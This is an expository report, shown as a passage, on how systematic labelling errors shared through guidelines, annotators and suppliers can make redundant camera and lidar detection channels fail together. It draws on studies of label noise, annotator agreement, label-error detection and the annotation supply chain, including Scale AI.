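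In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) blur images, reduce their contrast or add stray pixels, then have a pool of classifiers label them, so that the cause of each error is known. As contrast drops, a dog loses the details of its fur and snout and starts to look like a black cat. Stray pixels can close the gaps in a handwritten 5 and turn it into an 8. With some of these corruptions, the labels for CIFAR-10 matched the pattern of human disagreement more closely than an existing artificial benchmark did. Annotators who work from dark or rainy footage could make the same kind of error, and hiring different annotators would not remove its cause.

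Training methods designed for noisy labels give mixed results. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects examples with plausible labels for the other to learn from. According to *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 31% to 57% under concentrated errors and from 38% to 55% under feature-dependent ones. But Islam and colleagues found that Co-Teaching and another popular method, DivideMix, failed on some of their benchmarks in ways they did not when fallible raters made errors at similar rates. A method that copes with one type of error at a rate of 35% may therefore fail with another type at the same rate.

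### One wrong rule in two channels

Suppose two channels fail independently, each on 1% of inputs. They fail together on 1 input in 10,000. Now suppose both learned from labels made under one wrong rule that covers 0.5% of inputs, and both always fail on those. The joint failure probability becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01² = 0.0051,

or about 1 in 200. Joint failures are now about 50 times as frequent, although each channel's own failure rate has only risen from 1% to 1.5%. A developer who tests the channels one at a time would see accuracy drop from 99% to 98.5%, and would see no drop at all if the test labels follow the same rule.

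A real example comes from *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), which audits a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The benchmark sorts the pages into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Some pages are placeholders that contain only a notice that the image is not available online. They fit none of the categories, but about three quarters of them are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, including some that use only the page image and others only its text. All 45 classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as advertisements, even the 11 that had other labels.

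This is what the most-frequent-label argument predicts. It also resembles the case of the camera and lidar networks, since models with different inputs learned the same mistake from the same labels. A voter comparing their outputs would have found perfect agreement. Placeholder pages are an easy case, though, because they look nearly identical and any classifier can recognise them. Kneeling people vary much more, so two networks might not learn the rule as completely.

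Driving data provides less direct evidence. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated several public datasets, including KITTI, a set of street images recorded from a car. Three detectors of different designs, all trained on KITTI's original labels, scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 against those labels but only about 27 against the fuller ones. Three other detectors, which search for objects by name and had not been trained on KITTI's labels, scored higher against the fuller labels, though not always by much. This suggests that the first three had learned to miss what the original annotators left out. However, some of the omissions were deliberate, because KITTI marks parts of its images as regions to ignore. The scores also do not show whether the first three detectors missed the same objects.

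### Memorised random errors

Random label errors can also cause joint failures, because large networks can memorise individual training examples, including those with random labels. Drory and colleagues guarded against this by stopping training early, based on results on a validation set. Without such a precaution, two channels trained on the same data can both memorise the same error, such as a bounding box the annotator forgot to draw.

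Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes memorising harder. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* reports that dropout improved test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at least 18% in relative terms under uniform and class-dependent errors, but by only 2% to 6% under feature-dependent ones. This fits the idea that much of the harm from random errors comes from memorising, while a network learns systematic errors as if they were part of the correct pattern.

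A memorised error matters only if the vehicle later receives an input much like the memorised one. Such inputs would be rare on varied roads but common for a shuttle bus that passes the same parked van every day. They can also be common in benchmarks. Larson and Leach found that 35% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, often because two pages were copies of the same form.

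Random labelling slips that networks memorise differ from one dataset to another, so giving each channel its own recordings and labels removes most of the dependence they cause between channels. The experiments above measured the accuracy of individual networks, so they don't show how many joint failures memorised slips cause.

### Automated label-error detection

Developers can search a dataset for wrong labels automatically. One widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed and released as the software package cleanlab. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

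1. Divide the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and have it predict the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class across the examples labelled with it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Look for examples whose probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold, and count each as a likely error.
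4. Use the counts to estimate how often each class receives each wrong label, then remove the suspect examples and train again.

In Northcutt and colleagues' example, a picture of a dog has the label "fox". The model gives the picture a 0.9 probability of being a dog, which is above the 0.8 threshold for dogs, so the method flags the label. On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

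Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds label errors exactly if the model's probabilities are accurate enough and each label is more likely for objects of its own class than for objects of any other. They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A slip fits this assumption well. If an annotator forgets 5 out of 100 standing pedestrians, the model learns from the other 95 and gives the forgotten ones a high probability of being pedestrians.

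The assumption fails in the kneeling driver example, because the chance of a wrong label is 100% for kneeling people and close to zero for everyone else. Dividing the data does not help, since all four parts follow the same guideline. A model trained on three parts learns that kneeling people are background, so its predictions for kneeling people in the fourth part match the wrong labels.

Larson and Leach measured how many label errors confident learning misses when the errors are systematic. Their review of RVL-CDIP had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. It found the fewest when used with the most accurate of the eleven models. Larson and Leach attribute the failure to undefined category boundaries, which cause the same errors to recur throughout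 the dataset, so the models learn them as a convention. Confident learning was still useful for deciding which pages to review first, because 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged had a wrong label. A reviewer who starts with those pages finds errors several times faster than one who picks pages at random.

Tools that find label errors in object-detection datasets also perform poorly on real errors. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least eleven people to judge each object, compared their judgements with the original labels, and used the differences to test three published methods. On KITTI, these methods found between 16% and 34% of the label errors. A simpler approach found 62%. It ran Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects by name, and ranked the detected objects missing from the labels by confidence. About 57% of the objects it flagged were real errors. On Cityscapes, the same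 approach found only 44% of the label errors, and most of its alarms were false.

Grounding DINO had not learned KITTI's labelling rules, which probably helped it find objects that those rules leave out. But the people who labelled its training data also followed some convention, and if that convention excludes kneeling people too, the detector may also miss them.

Human review can find systematic errors, provided the reviewers don't apply the rule that caused them. RVL-CDIP had no published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write them before anyone could call a label wrong. Seven students then spent about two years checking the 400,000 pages. They noticed some patterns, such as press releases appearing under both "news article" and "presentation", only after seeing most of a category. An earlier check of 1,000 pages per category had slightly underestimated the error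 rate. New cases kept turning up that the definitions did not settle, so Larson and Leach revised the definitions throughout the review.

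## The FIGNEWS annotation contest and the effect of a shared guideline

Larson and Leach had to write definitions for pages that others had labelled without any. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest in which several teams labelled the same set of Facebook posts about the Israel–Gaza war, each under a guideline it had written itself.

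### Sixteen guidelines for the same posts

The organisers collected 15,000 posts in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi, and added machine translations into English and Arabic. On the bias task, annotators gave each post one of seven labels, such as "unbiased" or "biased against Israel". The organisers fixed the labels, but each team decided what counted as bias. Sixteen teams with 85 annotators took part in this task, and every team labelled the same 1,800 posts. To measure agreement within a team, the organisers set aside other posts for several of its members to label.

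They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of posts unbiased and the rest biased. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of posts by chance, so actual agreement on 90% gives a kappa of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. In the contest, annotators on the DRAGON and Eagles teams agreed with their teammates on about 75% of posts, but kappa, which FIGNEWS multiplies by 100, was 36 for DRAGON and 56 for Eagles. DRAGON's annotators probably used one label for most posts, which would raise the agreement expected by chance.

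On average, kappa was 44.5 within teams and 21.9 between teams. A second task, on propaganda, had six teams and showed a similar difference, with 40.1 within teams and 19.1 between them. The organisers also scored each guideline against an eight-item checklist, which included whether it gave examples and explained how to handle ambiguous posts.

| Team | Checklist items met | Kappa within the team | Kappa with other teams |
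|---|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 7 | 78.8 | 27.7 |
| JusticeLeague | 4 | 64.4 | 19.9 |
| Sina | 3 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
| The Lexicon Ladies | 7 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| Ceasefire | 8 | 26.6 | 24.2 |
| SQUad | 8 | 23.4 | −0.2 |
| Average of all 16 teams | 6.1 | 44.5 | 21.9 |

NLPColab's 21 annotators had a kappa of 78.8 among themselves, twice that of the Lexicon Ladies, but other teams agreed slightly less with NLPColab than with the Lexicon Ladies. A customer who hired NLPColab and saw its internal kappa would probably still consider the labels reliable.

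The guidelines may not explain the 22.6 points. Teams with more complete guidelines did not agree more internally. Across the 16 teams, the correlation between checklist score and within-team kappa is about −0.34, which with so few teams is compatible with no relationship. Teammates also shared training and background, and the organisers note that some teams may have joined because of opinions they already held. A prize for the highest internal agreement gave teammates a reason to align their answers.

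High agreement also doesn't show that the labels were accurate. The contest had no correct answers to compare them with, so a team with a kappa of 78.8 could be consistently wrong. Whether a news post is biased is also much more a matter of opinion than whether a person is standing in the road. Teams would probably differ far less on most pedestrians, but they could still differ widely on cases that depend on a definition, such as the kneeling driver.

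### Separating the guideline from the team

An experiment with four groups of annotator pairs could separate the two causes. FIGNEWS supplies only two of the groups.

| | Same guideline | Different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| **Same team** | 44.5 | Not measured |
| **Different teams** | Not measured | 21.9 |

If two unconnected teams with the same guideline agreed about as well as teammates do, the guideline would explain most of the difference. A developer who hired two contractors but gave them the same guideline would then gain little independence. If the two teams agreed no better than the FIGNEWS teams did, training and background would matter more, and a second contractor would help even under the same rules. The experiment would also need correct labels, made by people who follow neither guideline, because redundancy depends on whether the two teams make the same mistakes, and an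 agreement score does not distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers.

No published study appears to fill all four cells for human annotators, but several come close. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, so that no group had a shared history, and had them judge whether the same 200 tweets were hateful. Kappa was 0.78 in the group given detailed rules, 0.20 in the group asked for personal opinions and 0.15 in the group given only a short definition. A detailed guideline can therefore produce high agreement among strangers. The study did not compare groups with different detailed guidelines, so it does not show how far such groups would differ.

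Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, compared agreement among workers given the same instructions with agreement among workers given different ones. They asked crowdworkers to mark the words in a film review that supported its verdict, and varied how they explained the task. Agreement was highest among workers who were told to test whether removing a word would make them less confident of the verdict. Workers with different instructions mostly agreed poorly. Workers who saw long phrases marked in the sample answers marked 45% of the words, compared with 36% for those who saw single words marked. But most of these findings disappeared on a second dataset of common-sense questions, where people agreed well whatever their instructions. Guidelines seem to have most influence where common sense does not settle the answer.

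In medical imaging, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested each of three sets of instructions with each of five labelling providers (four companies and the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk). The instructions were a short text, a longer text, and the longer text with pictures. Annotators outlined surgical instruments in 234 video frames. Each provider used different people for each set of instructions, and four people labelled every frame in each of the 15 combinations, which gave 14,040 annotated images. The longer text made no measurable difference compared with the short one. Adding pictures to it reduced severe errors, such as missing an instrument entirely, at all five providers, by 14% to 52%.

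In this design, different teams worked under the same guideline, but Rädsch and colleagues compared their outlines only with reference labels, not with one another. Comparing the teams' annotations could still show whether two companies with the same instructions missed the same instruments. The published results show that one change to a guideline can reduce the error rates of five separate providers, mainly on difficult frames, such as dark ones or those with crossing instruments. A harmful change, such as a definition that excludes kneeling people, could plausibly increase errors across providers in the same way.

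*Quality Assured* (2024), a follow-up with 924 annotators, found that annotation companies' internal quality checks improved the annotations marginally at best, while better instructions helped substantially. A developer may therefore gain more from rewriting an unclear guideline than from paying for an extra round of checking. Practitioners in the car industry also report problems with unclear guidelines.

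There is also some evidence that teams develop rules they never write down. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two experienced annotators marked 30% and 25% of items as stigmatising, while a newcomer marked 67% and agreed with them hardly better than chance. The experienced pair had taken part in earlier rounds, in which disagreements led to discussions and changes to the guideline. But there was only one newcomer, so the cause could equally be that person's judgement.

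Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the full experiment with machine labellers in *SynthAVE*. Language models checked whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its colour. The researchers combined seven model families, which correspond to teams, with three prompts, which correspond to guidelines. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, and one family with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. However, all three prompts described the same task with the same three possible answers, so they differed less than two guidelines that define a pedestrian differently.

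### From different labels to different networks

Networks trained on different labels may differ less than the labels do. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labelling interface. All five gave the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, but one asked about both on a single screen, while the others split the questions up in various ways. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across the versions.

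Kern and colleagues then trained language models on the labels from each version and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 when they compared each tweet's most common label across two versions, but between 0.75 and 0.84 when they compared the predictions of models trained on those versions. Training probably averaged out much of the disagreement among individual annotators, as it does with random label errors. The models also started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same tweets, which would make them more alike. Two channels may therefore be less independent than a comparison of their training labels suggests.

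### Label convergence in object detection

Agreement between annotators also affects how a developer should read a detector's test score. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, studied 5,000 images from LVIS, a dataset of everyday scenes with 1,203 object classes. Two people had labelled each image under the same guideline. The researchers treated one person's boxes as the ground truth and the other's as a detector's output, swapping the roles at random. They calculated mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects, naming them correctly and placing boxes accurately.

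The annotators scored about 65 against each other, with a 95% interval of 62.6 to 67.5 across 1,000 random samples of the images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst interpret this interval as the upper limit on a detector's score when the test labels contradict one another. The best detector they considered scored 66.8, close to the upper end of the interval.

They also explain how a detector could exceed this ceiling. In one LVIS image, one annotator included the drawer below a cupboard in the cupboard's box, while the other left it out. The guideline did not settle the question. If most annotators happened to include drawers, a detector would learn to do the same and match most of the test labels, even though two randomly chosen annotators often disagreed. Its high score would partly reflect the majority's habit, which two channels trained on these labels would share.

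Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst made the same calculation for two datasets that another group had re-annotated under different guidelines. Comparing the old and new labels gave scores of only 28.4 on COCO, a widely used set of photographs, and 20.6 on Open Images. The large difference from LVIS may not be due to guidelines alone, because the datasets also differ in content, and the re-annotations covered only five classes and had files missing. Scores also varied among datasets with a single guideline, from 47 for chest X-rays to 82 for historical documents, even though the X-ray score used a more lenient test of overlap. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst did not use COCO or Open Images to estimate a ceiling because of the different guidelines and the gaps in the re-annotations.

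### The effective number of annotators

Many labelling projects judge quality by agreement between annotators, but a project can raise agreement without checking accuracy. In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three batches of 50 documents, discussing their disagreements and revising the guideline after each batch. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88, after which each remaining document went to a single annotator. The discussions may well have improved the labels, but kappa would have risen just as much if the group had settled on a wrong rule.

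A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence several annotators provide if they tend to make the same mistakes. Let n be the number of annotators and r the average correlation between their errors. If their errors vary equally, the variance of the average of n errors is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single one. With independent errors the factor would be 1/n, so the annotators are worth

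n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five annotators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. Ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2, because n_eff can't exceed 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged how one sentence relates to another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models came from seven families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The 21 combinations of models and prompts in SynthAVE were equivalent to about 2.6 independent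 judges.

The formula needs the correlation between annotators' errors, which can only be measured by comparing their labels with correct ones. Raw agreement is not a substitute, because accurate annotators agree simply by being right. The formula's result is also an average over all inputs, so it can look reassuring even when a wrong rule that rarely applies makes every annotator fail. Suppose five annotators each make independent slips on 10% of inputs, and a wrong rule makes all of them fail on another 0.5%. The correlation between their errors is then only 0.04, and the formula treats the five as equivalent to about 4.3 independent annotators, although they are equivalent to only one on the inputs that the rule covers.

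### Repeated review under a shared bias

In quality control, a reviewer often passes or rejects a label, and the project team then decides whether to ask another reviewer. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that this process can make the team nearly certain of a wrong label if they treat the reviews as independent.

Their model describes each reviewer by the log-odds of a pass, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of passing and rejecting the label. Without bias, the log-odds are w for a correct label and −w for a wrong one, so a larger w means a more reliable reviewer. A shared bias in favour of the label adds d to every reviewer's log-odds. If d is greater than w, reviewers pass a wrong label more often than they reject it. Suppose the project team knows w but ignores the bias. After each pass, the team adds w to its log-odds that the label is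 correct, and after each rejection it subtracts w. Passes of the wrong label then outnumber rejections in the long run, so the team's confidence in it approaches 100%.

Suppose unbiased reviewers are right 80% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four and each rejection divides them by four. If a shared bias makes reviewers pass a certain wrong label 80% of the time, ten reviews would typically give eight passes and two rejections, which multiplies the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. A project that started with even odds would then be 99.98% sure of the wrong label. The kneeling driver is a more extreme case, because every reviewer who follows the guideline passes the label despite the missing box.

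Accounting for the bias prevents false certainty but does not reveal the right answer. In this example, reviewers pass a wrong label under bias exactly as often as a correct label without bias. Yang and colleagues prove that no number of further reviews can then distinguish the two explanations. If the project began with even odds that the label was correct and a 20% chance that the bias was present, its confidence in the label would settle at 80%.

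A new label made from scratch can help only if the bias affects it differently from the reviews, relative to how reliable each is. An annotator who starts from an unlabelled image but follows the same guideline would also leave out the kneeling driver, while one using a different definition of a pedestrian might include the driver.

JABER, the method that Yang and colleagues build on these results, decides whether another check is worthwhile given the risk of accepting an error. In one simulation with a high penalty for errors, it accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a method that ignored shared bias. When the penalty was lower, it accepted more wrong labels than the simpler method (26.4% against 22.1%), because it minimises the total penalty for checks and errors rather than the number of errors. A safety project would therefore have to set a high penalty for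 errors. The simulations also gave the method the correct strength of each bias, which a developer who doesn't suspect the rule about kneeling people could not supply.

### Separate teams and separate rules as countermeasures

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists different teams and separate labelling rules as two forms of diversity, and these studies suggest that each addresses different errors. A second team makes its own slips and may not share the first team's unwritten habits, but under the same guideline it follows the same written rules, including any bad ones. A second guideline can remove a bad rule from one channel, but annotators who apply both guidelines may carry habits from one to the other.

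Low agreement between two guidelines doesn't prove that their errors are independent. The guidelines could differ on how tightly a box should fit and whether a rider and a bicycle are one object, yet both define a pedestrian too narrowly, as someone who stands or walks. People who work separately can make the same mistake, as students did in the Knight–Leveson experiment, and this is more likely if both guidelines start from the same public dataset's conventions. An overall kappa doesn't show whether the guidelines differ on dangerous cases, so a developer has to check those cases separately.

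Separate rules also make the channels harder to compare. Suppose the camera channel learned to draw one box around a cyclist and the bicycle, while the lidar channel learned to box only the person. Both may work perfectly, but a voter that matches boxes will report a disagreement. If the voter tolerates large differences to avoid these false alarms, it may also miss real failures. A car that brakes when either channel detects a person doesn't need matching boxes, but its developer would still find it harder to identify faults from disagreements in recorded drives.

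The developer can reduce this problem by converting both outputs into a coarser form, such as whether an obstacle occupies a given part of the road. The cyclist then counts as an obstacle in both channels, and so does a kneeling driver who is a pedestrian under one guideline and an "other obstacle" under the other. But the conversion is a new shared component, so a mistake in it affects both channels.

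Testing has a similar problem if the verification dataset follows the camera channel's guideline, because the lidar channel will lose points for correctly following its own. Both channels need a common test based on the safety requirement, for example that the car must detect any person in its path, whatever their posture. Whoever writes that requirement can also overlook a case, and testing will then miss it even if the channels have separate teams and training guidelines.

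Two guidelines also cost more to write and maintain than one, and on a fixed budget both may be mediocre. Rädsch and colleagues' results suggest that a single guideline with good pictures can reduce errors at every contractor. Whether that gain outweighs the loss of diversity depends on which errors remain. No study cited here measures both effects on the joint failure probability.

A cheaper option is to use the second guideline only for checking. A separate team writes its own definitions and labels a sample of recordings that the first team has already labelled, and the developer examines the disagreements. If one guideline includes kneeling people and the other doesn't, a single scene of a kneeling person in the sample can expose the difference before either network is trained. Giving annotators an "uncertain" label would help. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide for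 Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, warn that without one, annotators guess or follow their own bias, and that the resulting errors are very hard to find later. The comparison can't find a case that both guidelines exclude, or one that the test cars never recorded.

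## Annotation suppliers in the car industry and the Scale AI deal

Labelled driving data often passes through several companies before anyone trains a network on it. Tier-1 suppliers sell carmakers complete systems, such as emergency braking, and buy parts and services, including annotation, from tier-2 suppliers. A carmaker may therefore not know who labels the data, and it may have to arrange for a second annotation team or a second guideline through contracts.

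### Interviews along the supply chain

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, asked 20 experts how labels go wrong. The study, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, consisted of 19 interviews of at least two hours each. Fourteen were with staff at six companies, including a carmaker and an annotation firm, and five were with researchers at four institutes. The team grouped about 1,050 transcript passages by the problem they described, merged overlapping problems and dropped those that came up three times or fewer. This left 18 types of error, of which six concern missing information, five inaccurate labels and seven inconsistency.

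Some of the errors would reach both channels of a redundant system no matter who labelled the data. The head of research at a tier-1 supplier described a project whose list of object classes came from the United States and had no class for trams. Annotators using the list might skip a tram or label it as a bus. If a carmaker sent this list to two annotation companies, both datasets would lack tram labels.

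A perception expert at an annotation company said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines to understand the rules. But shorter guidelines cover fewer unusual cases, and a data scientist at another supplier said that demanding both concise and complete guidelines was contradictory. The perception expert also said of customers' guidelines that "we frequently revise them". An annotation company that revises the guidelines for both channels could introduce the same mistake into each, even if the carmaker had two authors write them separately.

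The same expert gave red cars as an example of objects that annotators had systematically mislabelled, and suggested that supervisors might have interpreted the rules differently. One supervisor's interpretation can affect a whole team's labels, so two channels with different annotators can still share an error if they have the same supervisor.

Ambiguous instructions were the type of inconsistency mentioned most often. They may harm redundancy less than a clear but wrong rule, because annotators who interpret them differently make different mistakes.

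### Requirements that change on the way

A senior university researcher told the interviewers that carmakers define requirements but may not share them directly with suppliers. "By the time they reach annotators, the instructions are incomplete or altered," the researcher said. The number of channels affected by such a change depends on where in the supply chain it happens.

Suppose a requirement passes through three hand-offs: from the carmaker to a tier-1 supplier, from there to an annotation company, and from the company to its annotators. Each hand-off has a 5% chance of losing the rule that kneeling people count as pedestrians. A channel then loses the rule with probability

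1 − 0.95³ = 0.143.

If the two channels have only the first hand-off in common, because the tier-1 supplier hires a different annotation company for each, both lose the rule with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.95²)² = 0.059.

| Hand-offs that the two channels share | Probability that both lose the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Carmaker to tier-1 supplier | 5.9% |
| Carmaker to tier-1 supplier, and supplier to annotation company | 10.0% |
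| All three | 14.3% |

With these numbers, using a second annotation company cuts the probability from 10.0% or 14.3%, depending on how much the channels shared before, to 5.9%. Most of the remaining probability comes from the shared first hand-off. The carmaker can easily check for such losses by asking each annotation company for the instructions its annotators received and comparing them with the original.

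*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) used the same interviews to study how companies write and manage annotation requirements. Problems with unusual cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. In one example, similar to the kneeling driver, vague definitions left it unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A quality expert at the annotation company also said deadline pressure had reduced manual checks from 10% of the data to 5%.

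The effect of that cut depends on how often an error occurs. Suppose 20 scenes in a delivery each contain a kneeling person without a box. A random check of 10% of scenes has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. A 5% check has a 64% chance. Both figures assume a reviewer who doesn't follow the wrong rule.

Poor records make a shared error harder to trace. The head of research who described the missing tram class also said that their team couldn't trace which annotation version had caused which problem. A carmaker that discovers a bad rule in the camera labels needs to know which other deliveries followed the same version. Otherwise it has to search the lidar labels from scratch.

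### The limits of the interviews

The interviews show what practitioners remember and consider important, but not how often labels are wrong, because nobody inspected the datasets. The number of mentions is also weak evidence of how dangerous a problem is. The team dropped the least-mentioned problems, but even a rare error can make both channels miss a person.

Saeeda and colleagues chose the participants deliberately, all from two European countries and the UK. One author works at Kognic, an annotation company. The remark about altered requirements came from a university researcher, not from anyone at a carmaker or supplier, as did a remark about annotators who trusted automated tools too much. Four practitioners later reviewed the list of errors, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use. The two papers draw on the same interviews, so the second does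 not independently confirm the first.

None of the published findings concern redundant channels. They are good reasons for a safety analyst to check for altered requirements or a borrowed class list, but they can't be used to estimate how many joint failures these problems cause.

### Who labelled the public driving datasets

If a few companies label most driving data, two channels could share a supplier without their developers knowing. Public datasets are a useful place to look for such concentration because researchers describe how they made them.

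*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019) presented 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with cameras, lidar and radar. Scale AI, an annotation company in San Francisco, labelled them. In 2020, Scale and the lidar manufacturer Hesai published another driving dataset, PandaSet. At least two well-known datasets therefore have the same annotation supplier.

The evidence that Scale labelled Lyft Level 5, a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, is weaker. Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors, lists Lyft among Scale's customers, but Lyft may have bought other work from Scale. For the Waymo Open Dataset, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) credits "highly experienced human annotators" without naming their employer in its description of the labels. These annotators labelled the camera images and the lidar data separately, so a box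 forgotten in one set of labels is not automatically missing from the other, but the same people may have worked on both.

Labelling conventions can also spread without a common supplier. Caesar and colleagues published the class list, annotator instructions and database format for their nuScenes dataset to encourage standardisation across the industry, and Lyft adopted the format. Lyft did not necessarily adopt the labelling rules as well, and its dataset has 9 object classes, compared with 23 in nuScenes. The nuScenes licence permits only non-commercial use, so the dataset is more likely to influence commercial systems through its conventions than as training data.

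Company statements show that several car groups have used the same annotation supplier. In a press release about a funding round, Scale AI (2024) named General Motors and Toyota Research Institute among the organisations that trusted it. If two carmakers share a supplier, one channel might miss kneeling people in both companies' cars, but a second channel in each car could still detect them. Redundancy within a car is at risk only if the same supplier labels the data for both channels. This could happen unintentionally if a carmaker bought its camera and lidar systems from different tier-1 companies and both had hired Scale.

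### Meta's investment in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in a deal that valued the company at $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's shares in Scale carry no voting rights, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

Most of Scale's revenue came from developers of generative AI, several of which compete with Meta. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported that Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's $870 million revenue, and planned to leave. Customers often share unreleased data and prototypes with Scale, so Meta's rivals feared that Meta could learn their plans.

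OpenAI's chief financial officer first said that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed to Metz (2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*) that OpenAI was phasing out that work. The spokesperson said OpenAI had begun to withdraw before the deal because it needed more specialised data, so Meta's investment doesn't explain the whole decision.

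CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) reported in November that Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers, although Scale's chief financial officer said the company was still in business with all its customers. A year later, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) named OpenAI and Google among the AI developers that Scale's data team works for. The two companies may have kept or resumed some contracts with Scale, or the description may be out of date.

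| Customer | Reports from June 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to leave | Not on Scale's customer list in November 2025, but named as a client in December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Confirmed that it was phasing out the work | Not on the list in November 2025, but named as a client in December 2026 |
| xAI | Looking to leave | Not on the list in November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Backing away | Scale calls it a partner in government projects, which does not show that it buys labels |
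| Self-driving companies | Likely to stay | No figures for their spending |

Scale's rivals reported a rush of new business. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both companies had a commercial interest in making the shift look large.

### The market in late 2026

Scale survived the loss of customers. It told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). The company also says in *Scale's Next Era* (2026) that its data business did best in the second half of 2025 and is now profitable.

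Scale has been moving its investment from labelling to AI applications for large companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported in July that the applications business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. Faisal reports that Scale cut dozens of jobs in its data team in December and had about 1,300 full-time staff in mid-2026.

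Scale no longer features driving data prominently when it describes itself. *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* (Levin, 2025) presented the company's years of work for autonomous vehicles as the foundation for a newer robotics business. Scale's review of 2025 mentions ten new robotics customers but no carmakers. The four clients that Sina Finance listed in December 2026 are the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US defence department. Such lists are selective, so General Motors and Toyota may still be customers.

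The main lesson of the deal for redundant channels is how quickly a supplier relationship can change. Suppose a carmaker uses one company to label its camera data and another to label its lidar data, then decides to leave the first over secrecy concerns. The easiest replacement may be the company that already labels the lidar data, because it has a contract and trained staff. Both channels then have the same supplier, but no one has reconsidered the safety analysis.

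Labelling in-house doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The chief executive of Mercor, another annotation company, told Reuters that many AI developers wanted to employ their own annotators to protect their data. A carmaker that did this might still use one team for both channels. In the Chalmers-led interviews, a machine-learning expert at a carmaker warned that in-house teams may pass on rules in meetings without writing them down, so an analyst comparing the two channels' written guidelines could miss a rule they share.

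### Shared annotators and shared tools

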